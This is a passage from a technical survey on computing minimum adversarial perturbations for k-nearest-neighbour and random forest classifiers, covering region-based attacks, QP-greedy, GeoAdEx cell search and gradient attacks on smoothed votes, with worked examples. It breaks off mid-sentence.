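To see why this is optimal, take any input w with a different label from z. The polyhedra cover the whole space, so one of them contains w. The attack searches that polyhedron because its label differs from f(z), and it finds a point at least as close to z as w is. Ties aside, this point has the same label as w, so it is a valid attack.

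Convexity makes the inner minimisation easy, but this argument does not use it. The total time is s times a polynomial in m and d, so the attack is slow only when s is large.

The same attack works on decision trees. A decision tree applies threshold tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. The inputs that reach a given leaf form one polyhedron, so a tree with L leaves and depth D is (L, D)-decomposable, and the exact attack is fast. A random forest combines the outputs of T trees, and each combination of leaves, one from each tree, can form its own region, giving up to Lᵀ regions with at most DT constraints each. Ten trees with 32 leaves each have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Many of these are empty, but Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, counted the nonempty ones on several small datasets and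 found more than a million with only a few trees, so large forests need a shortcut too.

### The approximate region-based attack

Yang and colleagues use the training points to decide which regions to search:

1. Take the s′ training points closest to z whose training labels differ from f(z).
2. Find the region that contains each of these points. For k-NN, this is the cell of the k training points nearest to it, counting the point itself.
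3. Solve one program per region to find its closest point to z.
4. Return the closest of these candidates.

They set s′ to 50 for 3-NN and 100 for random forests. Finding the regions takes only one ordinary nearest-neighbour search per point. The result is never worse than moving z all the way to one of the s′ points, since each point belongs to its own region.

For k = 1, every region contains exactly one training point and has that point's label, so the attack becomes exact once s′ includes every other-class point. The approximate version came within about 5 per cent of the exact average for 1-NN on all nine datasets tested. For larger k, a region can have a different label from the training point inside it, and many regions contain no training point.

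### Regions that keep the old label

Yang and colleagues argue that the attack always returns a valid adversarial example, because each region it searches contains a training point whose label differs from f(z). This assumes that the classifier gives that training point its own label. The assumption fails in the earlier four-point example, where 3-NN labels b2 as A.

Suppose the attacker follows the four steps with s′ = 2. The region around b1 is the cell of {a1, b1, b2}, where B wins, and its closest point to z is 0.687 away, which is ε*. The region around b2 is the cell of {a1, a2, b2}. To enter it, z only has to move until b2 is closer than b1, which happens at about (−0.096, 0.104), a distance of 0.141. Step 4 picks this shorter perturbation, although the label there is still A.

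The attacker can detect the error here using the earlier lower bound of 0.684, since no successful perturbation can be shorter. The attacker can also prevent it by first running the classifier on the training points, then searching only regions where the predicted label changes. In the example, the attack then returns 0.687.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada label regions this way in LIRE, their method for forests, which searches the regions that contain at least one data point. Using the classifier's own output also identifies adversarial regions that step 1 would never select, namely those around same-class training points that the classifier mislabels.

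### Regions without a training point

Correct labels don't help if the nearest adversarial region contains no training point. For example, suppose z is at 0 on a line, with class A points at −0.6, −0.5, 1.7 and 1.8 and class B points at −0.4 and 1.6. The three points nearest to z are −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, so 3-NN returns A. If z moves right past 0.5, the B point at 1.6 replaces the A point at −0.6 among the three nearest and the label changes to B, so ε* is 0.5.

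Each B point has two A points close by, so 3-NN labels both B points as A. It outputs B only between 0.5 and 0.7, where there are no training points. After checking the labels, the attacker has no region left to search and finds no attack.

We now add three more B points at 5, 5.1 and 5.2. They share one cell, which has label B, and z enters it at 3.5. The attack returns 3.5, which is seven times ε*. It already uses every B point, so a larger s′ would not change the result. The error grows without bound as the three new points move farther away.

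The approximate attack searches a smaller share of the regions as k grows. The Diabetes dataset that Yang and colleagues use has 568 training points, which form about 30 million sets of three and 3.6 × 10¹⁵ sets of seven. Each set has its own region, though some of these regions may be empty. The attack can visit at most 568 regions, whatever the value of k.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada see an advantage in staying close to the data, because the altered inputs are more likely to be realistic. This is useful for explaining a decision to a person, but the restriction doesn't help in measuring ε*, and they find that LIRE's distances are larger than the exact ones.

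### QP-greedy: choose the winners, then release same-class points

Wang and colleagues start from the votes that the attacker needs. Their heuristic, QP-greedy, uses the reduced programs from the previous section, with m = (k + 1)/2 votes for a majority:

1. Choose a set J of m other-class points that all have the same label.
2. Solve the program that makes every point in J at least as close to the altered input as every same-class point. If it has no solution, choose another J and try again.
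3. Choose m − 1 same-class points whose constraints have positive multipliers in this solution.
4. Release these points by removing their constraints, solve the program again and return the result.

The points in J must have the same label because m votes for one label are a majority of k. Step 3 considers only positive multipliers for the reason given in the previous section.

The pseudocode doesn't specify the order in which to try the sets J. For 3-NN, Wang and colleagues suggest starting with the other-class point closest to z and trying partners for it in order of their distance from that point.

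In the four-point example, J can only be {b1, b2}, and the first program gives the distance of 2.304 from the previous section. Each A point has two constraints here, one for each B point:

| Constraint | Multiplier in the first solution |
|---|---|
| b1 at least as close as a1 | 1.909 |
| b2 at least as close as a1 | 0.691 |
| b1 at least as close as a2 | 0 |
| b2 at least as close as a2 | 0 |

Only a1 has positive multipliers, so the attacker releases it, and the distance falls to 0.687, which is ε*.

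If the first J has a solution, QP-greedy solves only two programs, whatever the value of k.

QP-greedy also finds the minimum in the line example where the region-based attack returned 3.5. It starts with the B point at −0.4 and pairs it with the B point at 1.6. Both are at least as close to z as every A point once z reaches 0.55. The only positive multiplier belongs to the A point at −0.5, and releasing that point reduces the distance to 0.5.

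With more than two classes, constraining only the points of class A isn't enough, because A can win without a majority. The attacker can rule this out by adding constraints for all training points outside J except the released ones. All of J is then among the k nearest neighbours, and its label has a majority.

### When the greedy choice fails

The other-class points nearest to z may be a poor choice for J if same-class points lie between them and z. For example, z could again be at 0 on a line, this time with A points at 0.9 and 1 and B points at 1.1, 1.2, −1.3 and −1.4.

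QP-greedy picks the B points at 1.1 and 1.2. They are the two B points nearest to z and are close to each other, so both ways of choosing a partner give this pair. The first program moves z to 1.1. Releasing the A point at 1 moves z back only to 1.05, because the B point at 1.2 must still be as close to z as the A point at 0.9.

The better pair is on the left. With the A point at 0.9 released, the B points at −1.3 and −1.4 win as soon as z passes −0.2. So ε* is 0.2, and QP-greedy's answer is more than five times as large. This ratio has no upper limit. For example, with A points at 0.98 and 0.99 and B points at 1, 1.01, −1.02 and −1.03, QP-greedy returns 0.995, while ε* is 0.02.

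The region-based attack does well here because, with s′ = 3, it includes the B point at −1.3, whose cell has label B and begins at −0.2. Each heuristic can succeed where the other fails, so an attacker with enough time can run both and keep the shorter valid perturbation.

Even with a good J, QP-greedy can release the wrong points. If several same-class points have positive multipliers, the best one to release isn't obvious. For 3-NN, the attacker can try them all, as in the previous section. For k of 5 or more, releasing one point can give a positive multiplier to another that had none in the first solution. Choosing all m − 1 points at once can therefore miss the best combination, and the first solution may have fewer than m − 1 points with positive multipliers.

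Step 2 can also reject a good J. Suppose an A point lies exactly halfway between two B points. Wherever the input is, this A point is closer than the farther of the two B points, so the first program has no solution. The attacker then tries another J, even though the two B points could outvote the A point if all three were the nearest neighbours. Releasing the A point before the first solve would have allowed that outcome.

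Another way to avoid choosing J badly is to leave the choice to an integer-programming solver, as in the previous section. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) gives each training point a binary variable, which is 1 if the point is among the k nearest, and adds a variable for the radius of a ball around the altered input that contains exactly these k points. The solver can then compare each point's distance with this radius instead of comparing the training points in pairs.

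### What a result from either attack guarantees

If the final label has changed, either attack gives a valid upper bound on ε*, but with no guarantee of how close the bound is to ε*. Artelt and colleagues define a c-approximation algorithm as one that never returns more than c times the optimum. The line examples show that neither attack meets this definition for any fixed c, because their errors can grow without limit.

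With more computation, the region-based attack can continue only until it runs out of training points, while QP-greedy can keep trying new choices of J and new points to release. QP-greedy would become exact for two classes if it tried them all, but that would again require the full combinatorial search. Sitawarin and colleagues gave both attacks more time on three datasets and found little or no improvement in most settings. They attribute this to the order of the search, because the extra cells are not necessarily the ones closest to z.

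The attacker can judge a particular result by comparing it with the quick lower bound for odd k. In the line example where QP-greedy returns 1.05, the bound is 0.2, so ε* might be much smaller than 1.05. The gap doesn't show whether the attack's result or the bound is far from ε*.

The table of bisector distances used for the bound can also help in choosing a better J. For 3-NN, the relevant value is the second-largest distance in each B point's row. In the line example, this is 0.15 for the B point at −1.3, 0.2 for −1.4, 1 for 1.1 and 1.05 for 1.2. Choosing the two points with the smallest values gives the pair on the left, and QP-greedy then finds the true minimum of 0.2.

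## Searching outwards from the input, cell by cell

The attacks in the previous section can miss a nearby adversarial cell because they use training points to guide the search. GeoAdEx starts from the input and searches order-k Voronoi cells in order of their distance from it. The exact version therefore reaches the nearest adversarial cell first. Sitawarin and colleagues posted the method in November 2020 and revised the paper in November 2021.

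The idea comes from research on neural networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into convex regions with flat sides, and its output is linear within each region. The GeoCert algorithm, from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), searches these regions outwards from an input. GeoAdEx does the same with order-k cells.

### Crossing one facet at a time

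If no two training points coincide, crossing a facet of an order-k cell replaces exactly one of the k neighbours. The facet lies on the bisector between the point that leaves and the point that enters. A cell therefore has at most k(n − k) facets, one for each possible exchange. The attacker can find the label on the other side of a facet by recounting the votes.

GeoAdEx stores facets in a priority queue, a list that always returns the entry with the smallest distance from z. The search has four steps:

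1. Find the k training points nearest to z, mark their cell as visited and put its facets in the queue.
2. Remove the closest facet from the queue. If the cell on its other side is already marked, remove the next one.
3. If the new cell is adversarial, stop. The distance to the facet is ε*.
4. Otherwise, mark the new cell as visited, add its facets to the queue and go back to step 2.

All distances are straight-line distances from z, so the search's route to a cell doesn't matter. Sitawarin and colleagues define adversarial cells by the true label, but their pseudocode doesn't check the starting cell, so an attacker who uses it should first confirm that the classifier classifies z correctly.

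In the four-point example with k = 3, the search starts in the cell of {a1, a2, b1}. The table lists the bisectors the search considers in that cell and the next.

| Current cell | Exchange | Distance to bisector | Distance to facet | Cell on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2, b1} | b2 replaces b1 | 0.141 | 0.141 | {a1, a2, b2}, label A |
| {a1, a2, b1} | b2 replaces a2 | 0.684 | 0.687 | {a1, b1, b2}, label B |
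| {a1, a2, b1} | b2 replaces a1 | 0.915 | no facet | empty |
| {a1, a2, b2} | b1 replaces b2 | 0.141 | 0.141 | already visited |
| {a1, a2, b2} | b1 replaces a2 | 0.400 | 0.687 | {a1, b1, b2}, label B |
| {a1, a2, b2} | b1 replaces a1 | 1.600 | no facet | empty |

The closest facet, at 0.141, leads to another class A cell, because crossing it only replaces one B vote with another. The next facet that leads to an unvisited cell is at 0.687. It borders the adversarial cell, so the search stops with ε* = 0.687. Two facets tie at this distance because they meet at the corner (0.4, 0.558), the solution found earlier.

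GeoAdEx also solves the line examples that the two heuristics got wrong. In the example where the region-based attack returned 3.5, the closest facet of the starting cell is adversarial and 0.5 away. In the example where QP-greedy returned 1.05, the search first crosses a facet at −0.1, where the B point at −1.3 replaces the one at 1.1. It then finds the adversarial facet at −0.2, which gives the true minimum of 0.2.

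### Why the first adversarial facet is the closest

Until the search stops, every visited cell has label A. If an input w has a different label, the line segment from z to w starts in a visited cell and ends outside the visited cells, so it leaves them through a facet still in the queue. Therefore w is at least as far from z as the closest facet in the queue.

If that closest facet borders an adversarial cell, the point on it nearest to z is a successful attack, with ties counted as successes. No other attack can be shorter. ∎

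Jordan and colleagues reach the same conclusion by proving that facets leave the queue in non-decreasing order of distance. Their proof applies to any polyhedral complex, a collection of convex cells in which any two that touch share a whole face, such as a facet, edge or corner. Order-k Voronoi cells form such a complex. Sitawarin and colleagues rule out degenerate arrangements, in which too many training points lie on one sphere, and suggest adding a little random noise to each point if necessary. The noise slightly changes the classifier, so the attacker should check the final label with the original data.

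The proof also covers ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers and limits on pixel values. Jordan and colleagues show that if we intersect every cell of a complex with the same convex region, such as the box of valid images, the pieces still form a complex.

### What an unfinished search proves

If the search stops early, the distance to the last facet removed from the queue is a lower bound on ε*. In the example, stopping after the first removal gives a lower bound of 0.141. The attacker also has an upper bound of 0.687 by then, because the starting cell has an adversarial facet at that distance.

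The lower bound of 0.141 is poor compared with the 0.684 from the quick bound for odd k. An attacker can compute both and keep the larger. By the argument above, the distance to the closest facet that leads to an unvisited cell is also a lower bound once the new cell's facets are in the queue. In the example this distance is 0.687, which equals the upper bound.

For k = 1, Wang and colleagues' primal and dual programs already gave both an upper and a lower bound, although Sitawarin and colleagues write that no earlier attack on k-NN guaranteed both. GeoAdEx adds a lower bound for larger k that keeps improving until it equals ε*.

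The experiments on neural networks suggest that this can be useful when time is short. Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with mixed-integer programming on a small MNIST network, with five minutes per image, which was too little for either method to finish. GeoCert's lower bound was larger for every image, but part of the difference arose because the mixed-integer method tested only radii that doubled each time (0.5, 1, 2 and so on). When both methods ran to completion on a network with 40 ReLUs, GeoCert averaged 21.9 seconds for the ℓ2 distance and mixed-integer programming averaged 5.8 seconds.

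### How many cells the search must visit

The search has to visit every cell whose distance from z is less than ε*. In the worst case, these are nearly all the nonempty order-k cells, so the combinatorial growth described earlier still applies to GeoAdEx. It is fast only when few cells are closer to the input than the nearest adversarial one.

The vote at z sets a minimum number of crossings. With two classes, each crossing can move at most one vote from A to B, so if all seven neighbours in a 7-NN vote belong to A, the shortest path to an adversarial cell crosses at least four facets. Each intermediate cell can have many other facets that don't lead towards an adversarial cell, and the search must still explore those that are close enough to z.

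GeoCert can skip some regions when the classifier is a neural network. The network's outputs change at a limited rate, so an input where one label scores far above the others must be some distance from the decision boundary. GeoCert can add this distance to the distance from z when it orders the facets. This doesn't work for k-NN, because its votes jump at the facets.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest merging neighbouring cells when the merged region provably contains no adversarial cell. The two class A cells in the example would be natural candidates, since they differ only in which B point votes. But the adversarial cell cuts a wedge out of their union, so the union isn't convex and a merged cell would need some approximation.

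As in the exact attack for k = 1, the search can ignore any facet farther away than the best distance found so far, ε̄. GeoAdEx takes its initial ε̄ from the result of Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient attack and lowers it whenever it finds a closer adversarial facet.

If the first attack is optimal, no closer adversarial facet exists, so the queue may run empty before the search removes an adversarial facet from it. In the exact version, this proves that ε̄ equals ε*, and the code should treat it as a success.

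### The distance to a facet, and bisectors without one

Let U be the k neighbours that define the current cell. To measure the facet where q replaces p, GeoAdEx finds the closest point that lies both in the cell and on the bisector of p and q:

$$\min_x\ \|x-z\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-u\|\le\|x-v\|\ \ \text{for } u\in U,\ v\notin U,\qquad \|x-p\|=\|x-q\| .$$

This is another quadratic program, and the square root of its minimum is the distance to the facet. GeoAdEx solves the dual with greedy coordinate ascent.

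The distance to a bisector can be smaller than the distance to the facet on it. In the table, for example, the bisector of a2 and b2 is 0.684 away, but the facet on it is 0.687 away.

Some bisectors, which Sitawarin and colleagues call inactive, don't touch the cell. In the starting cell, the bisector of a1 and b2 is inactive because an input on it would need both x ≥ 1.6, to be at least as close to b1 as to b2, and x ≤ −0.2, to be at least as close to a2 as to b2.

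The dual shows this too. The conditions are

$$2.2x-2.4y\ge-0.46,\qquad -1.4x-2.4y\ge-1.9,\qquad -x+2.4y=2.38 .$$

Multiplying the three constraints by 2, 1 and 3 and adding them gives zero on the left side and 4.32 on the right, which is impossible. In the dual problem, multipliers of 2t, t and 3t give a value of 4.32t, which has no maximum. In general, if the cell is nonempty, a bisector is inactive exactly when its dual has no maximum.

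A solver can't follow the dual to infinity, but with an upper bound ε̄ it can stop as soon as the dual value exceeds ½ε̄². The facet then either doesn't exist or is too far away to matter, so the search can ignore it. The earlier screening rule also removes bisectors farther away than ε̄ before the solver starts.

When the solver reaches its step limit first, GeoAdEx accepts the facet only if the dual value has settled, the final point satisfies the constraints, and every positive multiplier belongs to a constraint that holds with equality. A facet can fail these checks just because its program converges slowly, and the search may then miss the cell behind it. The guarantee of optimality therefore depends on solving the programs accurately.

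### Which cells can adjoin the current one

For 2,000 training points and k = 3, each cell has 5,991 candidate bisectors, and almost all may be inactive. An attacker could compute the whole order-k diagram once and reuse it for many inputs, but this is practical only for small datasets with few dimensions.

Sitawarin and colleagues prove a theorem that shortens the list. Suppose two order-k cells share a facet, and crossing it from the first cell to the second replaces p with q among the k nearest neighbours. Then the order-1 Voronoi cell of q adjoins the order-1 cell of at least one of the k points that define the first cell.

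To see why, take an input w on the shared facet and draw the ball around w that passes through q. Apart from q, it contains only the k points on p's side. Now move the centre in a straight line from w to q, and shrink the ball so that q stays on its surface. Each new ball lies inside the previous one, so only those k points can ever be as close to the centre as q is. At the end of the move, q is the nearest point to the centre. When it first becomes the nearest, it ties with one of the k points, so their order-1 cells meet there. (We can choose w so that they share a facet and not just a corner.) ∎

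If no order-1 cell has more than ℓ neighbours, at most kℓ points can enter the current set, and each can replace any of its k members. This leaves at most k²ℓ bisectors to test instead of k(n − k). For 2,000 points on a line, where an order-1 cell has at most two neighbours, with k = 3, the number of bisectors falls from 5,991 to at most 18.

In high dimensions, however, an order-1 cell can adjoin almost every other cell, and finding its neighbours takes a lot of computation. GeoAdEx therefore tests all bisectors for k = 1 and uses an approximation for larger k.

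### Keeping only the m nearest points

The approximate version replaces the order-1 neighbours of each member with the m training points closest to it, leaving out points already in the set. It then tests at most k²m bisectors per cell. With m = 20, this limit is 180 for k = 3 and 980 for k = 7, compared with 5,991 and 13,951 in the exact version for 2,000 points. Each program also has at most k²m constraints.

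But neighbouring cells need not belong to nearby points. In the earlier example on a line, with A points at 0.9 and 1 and B points at 1.1, 1.2, −1.3 and −1.4, the starting set for 3-NN is {0.9, 1, 1.1}. With m = 1, the search skips −1.3 because 1.2 is the closest outside point to every member of the set, even though the order-1 cells of −1.3 and 0.9 are adjacent. The search finds the adversarial facet at 1.05 and stops, while ε* is 0.2. With m = 2, it also includes −1.3 and finds the minimum.

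The same omission invalidates the lower bound. With m = 1, the last facet removed is at distance 1.05, more than five times ε*. The proof fails because the segment from z to the nearest attack leaves the starting cell through a facet missing from the queue. An attacker who needs a certificate should use the quick bound for odd k, which accounts for all other-class points.

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that such omissions may be uncommon. For larger k, the members' lists together cover more points, and the search can still reach a missed cell from another neighbour. This is plausible but not guaranteed for a particular input.

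Leaving out training points also removes constraints from the distance programs. This can make the computed distance too small, as with the 1-NN bound for b2 computed without a2, or make an inactive bisector appear active.

GeoAdEx avoids this error by using the full set of bisectors whenever a facet leads to an adversarial cell. For other facets it uses approximate distances, which can change the order of the search, but the final distance is still an upper bound on ε*.

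### Choosing m, the time limit and the starting attack

A small m makes each cell faster to process but makes the search more likely to miss a nearby adversarial cell. If it does, it continues into more distant cells and may take longer overall. A large m makes misses less likely, but the search covers fewer cells in the time allowed. If time runs out, GeoAdEx returns the best upper bound it has, often the one from the starting attack.

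Sitawarin and colleagues varied the settings to see how they affected distance and running time. On Diabetes and on Covtype, which has 2,000 training points with 54 features, they counted how many of 100 test inputs reached the time limit:

| m | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 41 | 21 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Covtype | 24 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

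The fall between m = 5 and m = 20 is clear on both datasets. The rise at large m is only seven inputs on Diabetes and two on Covtype, which is weak evidence that large values do harm. The counts also don't show how close the returned distances are to ε*, because a search can finish in time and still miss the nearest cell.

The main experiments used m = 20, which is a reasonable first choice on this evidence. The best value depends on the dataset and the time limit, so a few values are worth trying on a small sample of inputs. A larger m becomes practical with more time per input. In the tests, a longer time limit always reduced the average distance.

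The starting attack also matters more on some datasets than on others. With k = 3 and a limit of 100 seconds per input, GeoAdEx took 561 seconds in total on Covtype with the gradient attack and 1,163 without it. The 602-second difference could come from as few as six or seven inputs that ran to the limit. On Fourclass, which has only two features, removing the starting attack raised the number of timeouts from 4 to 43 and quadrupled the total time. Across all seven datasets, the starting attack reduced the running time by 2 to 75 per cent.

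The upper bound helps partly because the approximate search can miss the nearest adversarial cell and, without a bound, would keep opening cells farther away. Once no unexplored facet is closer than the bound ε̄, the queue is empty and the search returns the starting attack's result. In the approximate version, an empty queue doesn't prove that this result is optimal.

On the Diabetes dataset, GeoAdEx performed about equally well when the starting attack took from 4 to 35 per cent of the total time. The paper suggests aiming for 10 to 20 per cent, or stopping the starting attack once its distance no longer improves much.

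## Gradient attacks on smooth approximations of the vote

The gradient of k-NN is zero inside every cell, so a gradient attack replaces the vote with a smooth substitute that changes in roughly the same places. It follows the substitute's gradient and then checks the result on the real classifier. This usually takes seconds per image, even for large k, but gives only an upper bound on ε*. GeoAdEx uses such an attack to get its first upper bound.

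### The soft nearest-neighbour classifier

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, studied whether adversarial examples made for one kind of model also fool others. To attack 1-NN, they used a soft version in which every training point votes, with a weight that falls with its squared distance from the input. The share of the vote for class c is

$$P_c(x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2}} .$$

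In the four-point example, class B has a share of 0.02 at z and only 0.34 at (−0.2, 0.908), the exact 1-NN solution. The points a1, a2 and b2 are equally far from that solution, so they have equal weights, and two of them belong to class A. A tiny step towards b2 changes the 1-NN label to B, but the soft classifier still returns A. The nearest point where the soft classifier's two classes tie is 1.05 from z, so even a perfect attack on it would overshoot ε* by 13 per cent.

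Adding a temperature T to the weights can bring the two boundaries closer together. Each weight becomes exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/T), so a low temperature concentrates the vote on the nearest points. The formula above is the case T = 1.

| T | Nearest point on the soft boundary | Distance from z | 1-NN label there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.76, 0.88) | 1.16 | A |
| 1 | (−0.07, 1.05) | 1.05 | B |
| 0.1 | (−0.17, 0.92) | 0.94 | B |

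At T = 10, distant points have almost as much weight as near ones. The attack ends 0.91 from a1 and about 1.7 from both B points, so it changes the soft classifier's answer but not 1-NN's. As T approaches zero, the soft solution approaches the exact one.

But a low temperature also makes the gradient vanish. The attacker wants to increase the loss −log P_A, and with two classes its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log P_A)=\frac{2}{T}\,P_B\,(\mu_B-\mu_A),$$

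where μ_A and μ_B are the weighted means of each class's training points. The gradient is proportional to P_B, which at z falls from 0.02 for T = 1 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for T = 0.1. In double-precision arithmetic, A's share then rounds to exactly 1.

The gradient's direction also gets worse. At T = 0.1, the two means are almost exactly b1 and a1, so the gradient at z points towards b1. In that direction, the 1-NN label changes only at a distance of 1.600, compared with an ε* of 0.930.

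A good temperature also depends on the units of the data. Multiplying every coordinate in the example by 10 multiplies the squared distances by 100, which has the same effect on the weights as lowering T from 1 to 0.01.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found a related effect in support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, which also sum terms that decay with squared distance. Narrowing the kernel could make gradient descent fail without reducing the classifier's accuracy, and they called this abrupt change a phase transition. A failed attack of this kind is weak evidence about ε*, because a point with a different label may be nearby even though the gradient doesn't lead to it.

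With two classes, the soft nearest-neighbour classifier is a kernel machine. Each B point has coefficient +1, each A point has coefficient −1, and the sign of the weighted sum gives the label. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* adds gradient-free attacks to check whether gradient attacks fail only because the gradient is uninformative, and the same precaution therefore applies here.

### One step along the signs of the gradient

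Papernot and colleagues attacked the soft classifier with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on neural networks. It changes every coordinate by the same amount ε, in the direction that increases the loss:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x)\bigr).$$

In the example with T = 1, the gradient at z is about (0.053, 0.029). Both components are positive, so the attack moves z to (ε, ε). The soft label changes at ε = 1.38, but the 1-NN label does not change until ε = 1.60. At (1.5, 1.5), B has 58 per cent of the soft vote, but a1 is still the nearest training point. The smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation has size 0.908.

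In one MNIST experiment, Papernot and colleagues set ε to 0.3, which was enough to fool nearly every model on the inputs made for it. If all 784 pixels change by 0.3, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 8.4. The exact attack on 1-NN finds perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 1.491. The two lengths are not directly comparable, because Papernot and colleagues wanted perturbations that transfer to other models and did not try to make them small.

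An attack with a fixed perturbation size can still estimate ε* if the attacker bisects over that size. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* does this with AutoAttack to estimate each input's distance from the decision boundary.

### Guide samples and a soft threshold

In a soft vote over the whole training set, many distant points can outweigh a few near ones. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack uses only m training points, called guide samples. Excluding the original class, it selects the class whose mean is closest to z and takes the m points of that class closest to z.

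One could try to pull the input towards the guide samples by minimising the sum of squared distances, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|x_i-(z+\delta)\|^2+c\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

But this loss has its minimum at

$$\delta=\frac{m}{m+c}\,(\bar x-z),$$

where x̄ is the mean of the guide samples. For every c, the input stays on the straight line towards that mean, so the attack is no better than the simple walk described earlier. With k = 3 and b1 and b2 as guide samples, it can't do better than 0.700, while ε* is 0.687.

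The actual vote depends only on which points are among the k nearest. Moving a neighbour even closer gains nothing, and neither does moving towards a point that never becomes a neighbour. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore put each distance through a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1:

$$\min_\delta\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\sigma\bigl(\|x_i-(z+\delta)\|-\eta\bigr)+c\,\|\delta\|^2,\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha t}} .$$

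The weight wᵢ is 1 for points of the target class and −1 for points of the original class. The threshold η stands for the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, so a guide sample much closer than η adds almost nothing to the loss. The steepness α, set to 4, acts like an inverse temperature.

Ideally, η would change as the input moves, but finding the k-th neighbour at every step is expensive. The 2019 paper uses one fixed value for all inputs, the average distance from a training point to its k-th nearest neighbour. In the example with k = 3, this average is at least 2.8. Both B points are within that distance of z, so the loss treats b2 as a neighbour although it isn't one. (The 2020 paper describes the earlier attack differently, with η starting at the distance from z to its own k-th neighbour.)

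The attack sets c by binary search, raising it after a success and lowering it after a failure. For the simple loss with b1 and b2, the attack succeeds at a distance of 1.09 when c = 1, but stops at 0.65 and fails when c = 3. The largest c that succeeds is about 2.65, which gives a distance of 0.700.

Sitawarin and Wagner ran five rounds of this search with 400 gradient steps each. To save time, they checked the label only at steps 320, 360 and 400, so the attack could miss a smaller successful perturbation at another step. They made little effort to tune the settings and did not test the parts of the loss separately.

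### The changes in the 2020 version

Sitawarin and Wagner revised the attack a year later. The new loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\bigl\{w_i\bigl(\|x_i-(z+\delta)\|^2-\eta^2\bigr)+\Delta,\ 0\bigr\}+c\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

The maximum with zero, called a hinge, replaces the sigmoid. The first attack was designed for cosine distance, which has a limited range. Euclidean distances can be much larger, which makes the exponential in the sigmoid overflow or underflow. The sigmoid also becomes flat at these distances. With α = 4, its slope is about 0.00002 for a guide sample 3 units outside the threshold. With the hinge, a guide sample on the wrong side of the threshold keeps its influence at any distance, and stops contributing once it is on the right side. The constant Δ is the small gap mentioned earlier that prevents ties.

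Half of the guide samples now come from the original class. The loss pushes the input away from these and towards the others. The attack also recomputes η and the guide samples every p steps, because both go out of date as the input moves. In the example with k = 3, η starts at 2.2, the distance to b1, but at the exact solution, (0.4, 0.558), it should be 1.885. All four training points are within 2.2 of the input there, so the old threshold would include four neighbours instead of three.

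Guide samples can go out of date in the same way. If an attack on 1-NN uses only b2 and a1 as guide samples, the best perturbation ends at the closest point on their bisector. The nearest training point there is a2, so the label is still A. Recomputing the guide samples adds a2. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest a p between 10 and 100, and used 20 in their comparison of attacks on plain k-NN.

The attack runs once from z and then once from each of the q nearest points of other classes. This helps it escape local minima, places where every small move increases the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. Starting from a point that already has a different label also guarantees at least one success. In the paper's text, the classifier must give the starting point a different label, but the pseudocode selects points by class, which can fail for the same reason as in the region-based attack.

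Using more guide samples makes success more likely but tends to make the perturbation larger. The attack therefore reduces the number of guide samples, m, after each success until it reaches k, or k + 1 if k is odd. With that many guide samples, bringing the hinge terms to zero guarantees a different label.

However, this condition is stricter than the vote. With k = 3 and m = 4, the terms get close to zero only if both B points are closer than both A points, which takes a perturbation of 2.304 instead of 0.687. The attack can still find a smaller one, because it regularly runs the real classifier during the descent and saves the smallest perturbation that has changed the label.

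When there are several classes, Sitawarin and Wagner also suggest repeating the attack with each of the other classes as the target and keeping the best result. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses targets in the same way for gradient attacks in general. The target only guides the search, and any misclassification found along the way counts.

The changes made a large difference. The table gives the mean ℓ2 perturbations for 200 test images of the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each digit.

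| k | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.434 | 2.748 |
| 3 | 3.913 | 2.967 |
| 5 | 3.976 | 3.091 |

The running time rose from about one minute to five. On the full MNIST training set with k = 5, the mean perturbation fell from 3.319 to 2.187, and the success rate rose from 97 to 100 per cent. Sitawarin and Wagner don't test the changes one at a time, so the results don't show which of them matter most. They consider only ℓ2 perturbations, because they believe gradient methods generally work poorly for finding the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation.

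### k-NN on neural-network features

Many systems apply k-NN to features that a neural network computes from the pixels, rather than to the pixels themselves. If φ(x) is the list of features of x, a gradient attack only needs to replace each distance ‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖ with ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(z + δ)‖. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. The convex programs don't carry over, because their constraints are linear in φ(z + δ) but not in δ, so the inputs that satisfy them need not form a convex region. An attacker could solve the programs in feature space, but there may be no image with the resulting features, and the closest features need not belong to the closest image. Gradient attacks avoid these problems but are not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. When Sitawarin and Wagner attacked 5-NN on the features from a network's last convolutional layer, the 2019 version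 of their attack succeeded on 94 per cent of MNIST images with a mean perturbation of 2.096, and the 2020 version succeeded on all of them with a mean of 1.518.

### Training a network to imitate the vote

An attacker can also train a substitute for the vote instead of writing down a formula. *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trains a small network block to predict the outcome of the k-NN vote, then attacks the block with ordinary gradient methods. It mainly targets k-NN on neural-network features, with k = 75.

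For a training input x, let pᵢ be the share of its k neighbours that belong to class i, qᵢ the block's prediction of that share, and t the label that k-NN returns. The block minimises

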